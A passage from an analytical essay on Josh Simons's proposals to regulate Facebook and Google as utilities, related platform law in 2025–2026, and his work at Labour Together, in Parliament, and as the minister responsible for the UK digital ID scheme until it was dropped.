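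The utility model may also be a poor fit for Facebook. Utility regulators have traditionally controlled prices and kept a fairly stable service running, whereas Facebook is free to users and constantly changing. Simons and Ghosh would answer that price control was just one of the regulators' tools, and that companies regulated under their proposal would keep considerable discretion over how to meet their obligations.

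The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow raised a related problem in a discussion that CJR quoted beside its interview. He said that rules that are expensive to follow mostly help monopolies, which can afford them when new competitors can't. He was talking about regulation in general, and the duties Simons proposes would apply only to companies with infrastructural power. But a growing rival would still take on those costs just as it became a threat to Facebook.

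From the left, Klikauer complains that Simons argues "what all good liberals argue", that regulating capitalism will be enough. He remarks that Karl Marx explained monopoly about 160 years ago. Klikauer nevertheless calls the utility proposal "surprisingly good" and doesn't offer a replacement. He also describes it as regulation by the state, which misses Simons's reason for bringing in citizens. But he is right that the proposal is moderate about ownership, since shareholders would still own Facebook and profit from it.

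Hu states the doubt more precisely. She accepts what Simons says about infrastructural power, but thinks he mentions only in passing that democracy should take priority over capitalism. She questions whether firewalls and assemblies would be strong enough, because the pursuit of profit drives the ranking systems and also frustrates attempts to regulate them. Parts of the Brookings paper support her. For example, it suggests that companies could decide how to implement a jury's recommendations on political advertising, and a company that expected to lose revenue would have reason to do so slowly. Simons has a partial answer in the case of the Chicago warehouse owners, who fought the Illinois law up to the Supreme Court and lost.

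### A ban on targeted advertising

Six months before the Brookings paper, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *From Private Bads to Public Goods* (2020), in which the law professors K. Sabeel Rahman and Zephyr Teachout also call for regulating Facebook and Google as utilities, along with Amazon. Their main rule would ban essential platforms from funding themselves with targeted advertising. Without such ads, they argue, the companies would have much less reason to track people, keep them online or promote inflammatory posts. They also think changing the business model avoids many of the free speech problems that come with deciding what a platform may show.

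Platforms could charge fees instead. Rahman and Teachout divide Facebook's annual revenue of about $55 billion by 2.2 billion users and get $25 per user, which they call surprisingly small. The average is misleading, though, because Facebook earned over $100 a year per user in the United States and Canada. A fee at that level would exclude some people from what the plan treats as essential infrastructure.

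The ban is simpler than Simons's system and probably harder to evade, but it doesn't settle who should decide how a subscription-funded feed ranks political news, the question he cares about most. The two plans would be fairly compatible.

### What the law did in 2025 and 2026

American courts have mostly treated the companies as a competition problem. In April 2025 a federal judge found that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising market, and the Justice Department asked her to make it sell its advertising exchange. Such a sale would be close to the separation that Simons and Ghosh suggested. In September another judge, who had already found that Google illegally maintained its monopoly in search, declined to make it sell the Chrome browser. But he restricted its exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some search data with competitors.

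Meta won its case in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that the Federal Trade Commission had failed to prove that the company was still a monopolist, because TikTok and YouTube now competed with its apps. The commission appealed in January 2026. The ruling weakens Ghosh's argument more than Simons's, since a company can shape public debate without dominating a market. But if people can easily switch to TikTok, they depend less on Facebook. Simons could say that TikTok should also be a utility, but his proposal would then start to cover a whole industry instead of two exceptional companies.

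The child safety cases of 2026 went further in regulating platform design, but Meta's settlement with the states and the New Mexico order are limited to protecting children, and Meta still decides how to rank political news.

European law comes closer to what Simons wants. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must explain the main factors in their recommendations and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling users. They must also assess the risks their systems pose to elections and public debate, reduce those risks and pay for independent audits. Vetted researchers can request data. These rules cover much of his transparency obligation and some of his public values obligation.

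A companion law, the Digital Markets Act, restricts how the companies combine personal data. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under it for making users either pay for an ad-free service or accept full tracking. Meta then agreed to offer a version with less personalised advertising from January 2026, a small step towards what Rahman and Teachout proposed.

Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required platforms to keep harmful content out of children's feeds. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to write rules for Google alone. In January 2026 it proposed requiring Google to rank results fairly. Regulating Google this way is a lot like the older idea of a utility, because a public body is setting special terms for a company that many other businesses depend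 on.

None of these laws creates the firewall that Simons wants around ranking or gives ordinary citizens a binding vote on it. Meta voluntarily came closer to a citizens' assembly in late 2022, when it worked with Stanford University on a forum where about 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. Meta helped choose the subject and was free to ignore the participants' recommendations.

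## Labour Together, Parliament and digital ID, 2022 to 2026

Simons moved into party politics before his book came out. In October 2022, according to the New Statesman, he became director of Labour Together, a think tank close to Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition. He left in 2024 to stand for Parliament. By the end of 2025 he was the junior minister responsible for a national identity system that much of the country might have come to depend on if it had gone ahead.

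### The think tank's line on AI

In November 2023 the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted a summit at Bletchley Park on the long-term dangers of AI. During the summit, Emily Middleton and Kirsty Innes argued in *AI-pocalypse?*, a paper for Labour Together, that Sunak was overlooking how technology was already affecting people in Britain. In the think tank's polling, existential risk ranked fourth among voters' concerns about AI, behind the spread of misinformation, which worried 82%, job losses (73%) and employers using AI to monitor or control staff (72%).

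Middleton and Innes took this as a reason to deal with present harms first. It isn't a very good reason, because voters' fears are weak evidence of how likely or how bad a catastrophe would be. The poll is a better guide to what Labour should talk about before an election, and working that out was part of the think tank's job.

They also found that people liked AI more when they heard about particular uses. For example, 69% supported using it to help hospitals predict admissions. But while 64% trusted the NHS with their data, only 39% trusted central government, and 58% worried that departments would share their data without their knowledge.

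A second Labour Together paper, on deepfakes, proposed a ban on "nudification" tools, which turn photographs of real people into pornographic images, according to The Christian Institute's *Labour think tank backs ban on AI 'nudification' software*. Under the proposal, Ofcom, the communications regulator, would fine web companies and search engines that did not take reasonable steps against harmful deepfakes. Labour's 2024 manifesto made a narrower commitment to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, but not the tools, according to Iptegrity's *Creation of deep fakes to be criminal offence under new law*. The think tank's proposal relies on a state regulator and includes none of the citizen participation that Simons recommends in his book.

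As director he presumably approved of this work, though other people wrote the AI paper. He was not responsible for BritCard, the compulsory digital identity that Labour Together proposed in June 2025, about a year after he left. Jonathan Ashworth was running the organisation by then, and had signed *AI can transform the UK* as its chief executive in January 2025. But a memo listed in Labour Together's *Reports & Insights* says that the think tank had "long supported the concept of a digital ID", so the general idea may go back to Simons's time.

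### On the back benches

Simons became MP for Makerfield, near Wigan, in July 2024. That October he told the Guardian that Westminster's reliance on Elon Musk's platform X was "totally wrong". This fits his older worry about infrastructural power, since politicians who depend on X for public debate also depend on its owner's decisions about how posts are ranked.

Simons gave his fullest speech on data in a February 2025 debate, republished as *Data (Use and Access) Bill* on the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament. The bill loosened some data protection rules and supported a market in digital identity checks. Simons argued that Britain had become too averse to risk and had given regulators too much discretion to avoid it. He thought elected politicians should decide openly which risks to accept, and take responsibility when things went wrong.

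He gave healthcare as his example of where to accept more. He wanted anonymised, publicly owned datasets covering the whole population, which the NHS could use both for research and to improve services. He asked whose interests "the privacy lobby" served, and suggested that think tanks and charities often block uses of data that working people want. He thought an elderly constituent who had been struggling for weeks to see her doctor would not mind her data being held in an anonymised database if it got her an appointment sooner.

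Labour Together's own polling partly supports him, since 80% of people thought secure sharing of medical records would be beneficial. But the same poll shows that he could not safely assume similar support for sharing by other departments. Campaigners might also reply that anonymised records can sometimes be traced to individuals, especially when they are combined with other data.

He called social media "a rare exception" to his view that the country worried too much. He wanted age checks to protect children, and he welcomed a provision to let researchers obtain online safety data from technology companies. The provision was similar to the transparency rule he had proposed with Ghosh. On copyright, he said only that Britain could protect its creative industries and still get the benefits of AI.

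He seems to have said almost nothing in Parliament about catastrophic risk from AI. In this speech he was glad that the bill was not about "killer robots or space-age AI", but he was commenting on priorities and did not argue that the larger dangers were unreal. He also did not use the debate to ask for the AI Equality Act from his book.

### How digital ID would have worked

Starmer, by then prime minister, announced the scheme on 26 September 2025, when Simons had been a minister for less than three weeks. It was meant to combat illegal working and make public services easier to use, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *UK government opens consultation on digital ID scheme* (2026). By July 2029, anyone starting a new job would have to prove their right to work with the government's digital ID. Computer Weekly's *Labour MP Josh Simons to lead digital ID scheme* (2026) notes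 that the plan surprised many people because it was not in Labour's manifesto.

Darren Jones, a senior Cabinet Office minister, led the digital ID scheme, and Simons answered for it in Parliament. On 9 January 2026 Simons took a second post, at the technology department, with digital ID as his main responsibility.

Jones later described the design to MPs in evidence that the Home Affairs Committee published as *New digital forms of ID* (2026). Most people would use the government's app to scan their passport and face. This check would establish their legal identity about as firmly as a passport does, whereas an ordinary login with a username and password doesn't prove who someone is.

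The app could then help one public body get an answer from another. In Jones's example, a parent applies for extra help for a child, and the officials handling the claim need to know whether the child has a particular diagnosis. If the parent consents, the NHS app might return a yes or no. The officials would not need the child's medical record, and the NHS would not have to copy it into a new database.

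Simons called this kind of system "federated". The alternative, which he repeatedly ruled out, was a single master database holding everyone's information.

### His defence of the scheme

Nearly three million people signed a petition against digital ID, which led to a debate on 8 December 2025. Simons's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Digital ID Debate* (2025), is his most complete defence of the policy. He described constituents who had to give the same information to one agency after another, and a man he had met in a pub who was trying to get basic details transferred from Bolton council to Wigan council. He argued that a credential that worked across government would spare them this. He said it would be free, and that people without smartphones or passports would get help in post offices and libraries.

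Simons also told MPs that he had gone into politics partly because private companies decided so much about how ordinary people encountered technology. He said digital ID would be a "vital public good" and that he was proud the government was building it itself and "not outsourcing it". He said Parliament would vote on what the credential could be used for, and the law would put firewalls between datasets. He reminded MPs that he had written a book about making sure democracy controls data.

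Some of these promises were firmer than the government's position. In March, a few days after Simons resigned, Jones told the committee that building the technology in-house was his "early personal view", subject to consultation. So the government may never have decided against outsourcing.

Public ownership also doesn't reassure people who mainly fear the government. In the book, Simons is wary of letting state-appointed regulators control public debate, and a critic could ask why ministers should be trusted with an identity system. His answer relied on Parliament, which is reasonable in a democracy, but a later Parliament could allow more uses than an earlier one had.

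### The critics on compulsion

Four days before that debate, the Conservative Mike Wood mocked the claim that digital ID would not be compulsory when nobody could get a job without it. He asked whether people would also need it to claim benefits. Simons did not rule this out, saying the consultation would cover possible uses (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2025). His later promise to prevent "scope creep" was hard to assess because the government had not yet decided the scope.

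Wood also pointed out that employers already had to check whether new staff could legally work. He asked how many people passed the Home Office's check and later turned out to have no right to work. Simons gave no figure, but replied that the current system was "not fit for purpose" and out of line with those of similar countries, which made Britain look weak on illegal working. Earlier in the session he had told a Labour MP that millions of checks still relied on paper documents, which left too much room for fraud.

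Mike Tapp, the immigration minister, told the Home Affairs Committee about a car wash owner who had employed an illegal worker after seeing a fraudulent passport. A digital check might have caught the fraud, but it would do less about employers who knowingly hire people off the books. Simons thought digital checks would make such employers easier to audit, but there would be no digital record to audit if an employer never ran a check.

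The government dropped the compulsory part within days of his January appointment. Employers would still have to make digital checks from 2029, but a worker could use a passport or a private verification company such as Yoti instead of the government's ID. One difficulty was Northern Ireland, where people have the right to identify as British, Irish or both. Tapp confirmed that the Home Office had raised concerns about this.

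Ministers disputed that they had made a U-turn. Full Fact's *Digital ID* quotes Starmer insisting that the checks would still be digital and mandatory. On 22 January, a Conservative asked Simons what "plan C" was now that the government had reversed its policy on compulsory ID (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2026). "It has not been," he replied, and then talked about digital checks. His answer was right about the checks but misleading about the ID, which he had just described in the same session as being for every citizen "who wants" one.

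The change dealt with the strongest objection to compulsion. It also weakened Simons's point about private companies, because some people would now choose Yoti or a competitor to prove their right to work.

### Privacy, and whether it would have been useful

Critics also feared surveillance. At the January session, Susan Murray, an opposition MP, said the system would mostly monitor law-abiding citizens. Simons had promised in December that police would not stop people to ask for the credential, and that the government would not track anyone's life.

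The federated design addressed one fear well, since a thief who broke into one department's records would not get the other departments' records. It protected people less well against tracking, because a system can keep medical and tax records apart and still log every time someone proves their identity. Protection against tracking would have depended largely on the rules for those logs, which the government had not written.

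The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, doubted that a digital ID would do as much for public services as real coordination between them, especially as the plan kept data within departments. Simons had presented that separation as a protection, but it also limited what the system could do. In January, the Labour MP Meg Hillier pointed out that departments had 13 different ways of recording an address, which would make it harder to match their records. Simons agreed that data quality was vital and quoted a saying from his time in AI, "garbage in, garbage out".

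### The question about AI-assisted decisions

In October 2025 an MP asked the Cabinet Office what the government would do to ensure that any AI-assisted decision or image recognition in the digital ID system could be explained, that a human would review it before it harmed anyone, and that people could correct or appeal it. The question raised concerns similar to those in Simons's academic work.

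Simons answered on 10 November that the government would hold a full consultation and was studying other countries' schemes and private companies (Parallel Parliament, *Proof of Identity*, 2025). He said privacy and security would be "hard-wired into the system from the start", and that it would follow best practice and existing law. He did not mention explanation, human review or appeal.

If the app wrongly decided that a woman's face did not match her passport, she might be unable to start a new job on time. Existing data protection law gave people some right to human intervention when a machine alone made a significant decision about them. But they would normally use that right after the decision, and the MP had asked about review beforehand. The public sector equality duty would also have applied, as it did to South Wales Police's facial recognition. Simons could have said that the government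 would test the face-matching for racial and sexual bias before launch, which is roughly what he and Frankel had wanted organisations to do.

In Simons's defence, officials usually draft written answers, and the government had not yet designed the system. But committing to human review would not have required a finished design, and he made commitments on other matters, such as the master database, before the consultation began.

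### A panel chosen by lottery

In December Simons had promised a consultation that would "engage in a different way" and said he would travel the country to listen to people. But in that debate he refused to let other MPs interrupt him, saying he was short of time.

The consultation opened on 10 March 2026, ten days after Simons resigned. Along with the usual questionnaire, the UK government announced a People's Panel of 100 to 120 people, chosen by lottery to be broadly representative of the country. According to Parallel Parliament's *Proof of Identity* (2026), its members would hear expert evidence in May and June and finish on 21 June. The polling company Ipsos would help run it. According to the UK government's *People's Panel on Digital ID*, an oversight group including MPs, peers and civil liberties specialists would advise on the design and help keep the material balanced.

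The panel is very like the mini-publics in Simons's book, but it isn't clear how much of it was his idea. Simons had been in charge of preparing the consultation until the end of February, but Jones told the Home Affairs Committee that he himself had asked for a more engaging way to consult the public. Jones also called the panel "a gamble", according to PoliticsHome's *Everything We Just Learned About Government Plans For Digital ID* (2026).

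The panel gave citizens a real chance to deliberate but no power to decide. The UK government's *Oversight Group for People's Panel on Digital ID* describes its purpose as letting the public discuss policy options and "influence decision making", so ministers could reject its recommendations. Ministers had also already settled the largest question, whether to build a digital ID at all. Introducing the consultation in Parallel Parliament's *Digital ID* (2026), Jones invited a national conversation on "how we will build and use digital ID".

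### His resignation and the end of the scheme

In February 2026 newspapers reported that Labour Together, under Simons, had paid the public relations firm APCO to look into journalists who had written about its late declaration of donations. The Guardian reported that he had falsely linked journalists to a pro-Kremlin network in emails to British intelligence. The prime minister's independent adviser on ethics found "no basis" for advising that Simons had breached the ministerial code, but warned that the story might continue to damage the government's reputation. Simons resigned as a minister on 28 February, calling the allegations a distraction. In May he called for Starmer to go, then gave up his seat so that Andy Burnham, the mayor of Greater Manchester, could stand for Parliament. Burnham won the by-election and became prime minister on 20 July.

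Two days before taking office, Burnham dropped digital ID. His spokesperson said its time and resources would go where they were most needed, such as the cost of living, according to New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026). Employers would still have to check people's right to work. The People's Panel had been due to finish less than four weeks earlier, but it probably had little influence on the decision, because Burnham had opposed digital ID since the week Starmer announced it. The privacy group Big Brother Watch credited the decision to campaigns like its own (*Andy Burnham set to scrap digital ID scheme*, 2026).

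The new government said it would use the savings to cut household electricity bills, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026). The official forecaster had estimated that the scheme would cost about £1.8 billion over three years, a figure Bruce (2026) repeats in *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme*. But most of that money was for work that had not begun. In March Jones had said the government was paying only for staff, the consultation and drafting a bill, and Burnham's ally Lucy Powell admitted the savings might not be large, according to Eastern Eye's *Burnham shelves digital ID scheme in cost of living push*.

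In September the National Audit Office confirmed in *Managing digital identity* (2026) that the government would not issue a digital identity, but said that questions remained about how people should verify who they are. One Login, the existing system for signing in to government services, predates the scheme, and a growing number of departments were using it by March.

Newspapers had speculated that Simons would become Burnham's head of policy, and by late summer Facebook posts were presenting this as fact. Simons confirmed to Full Fact that it was false (*Facebook posts wrong to claim former Makerfield MP is new head*, 2026). Graeme Cooke reportedly got the job in July, and journalists reported that Simons had decided to "take a breather" after the birth of his son. He doesn't appear to have made any substantial public statement about AI since leaving Parliament.
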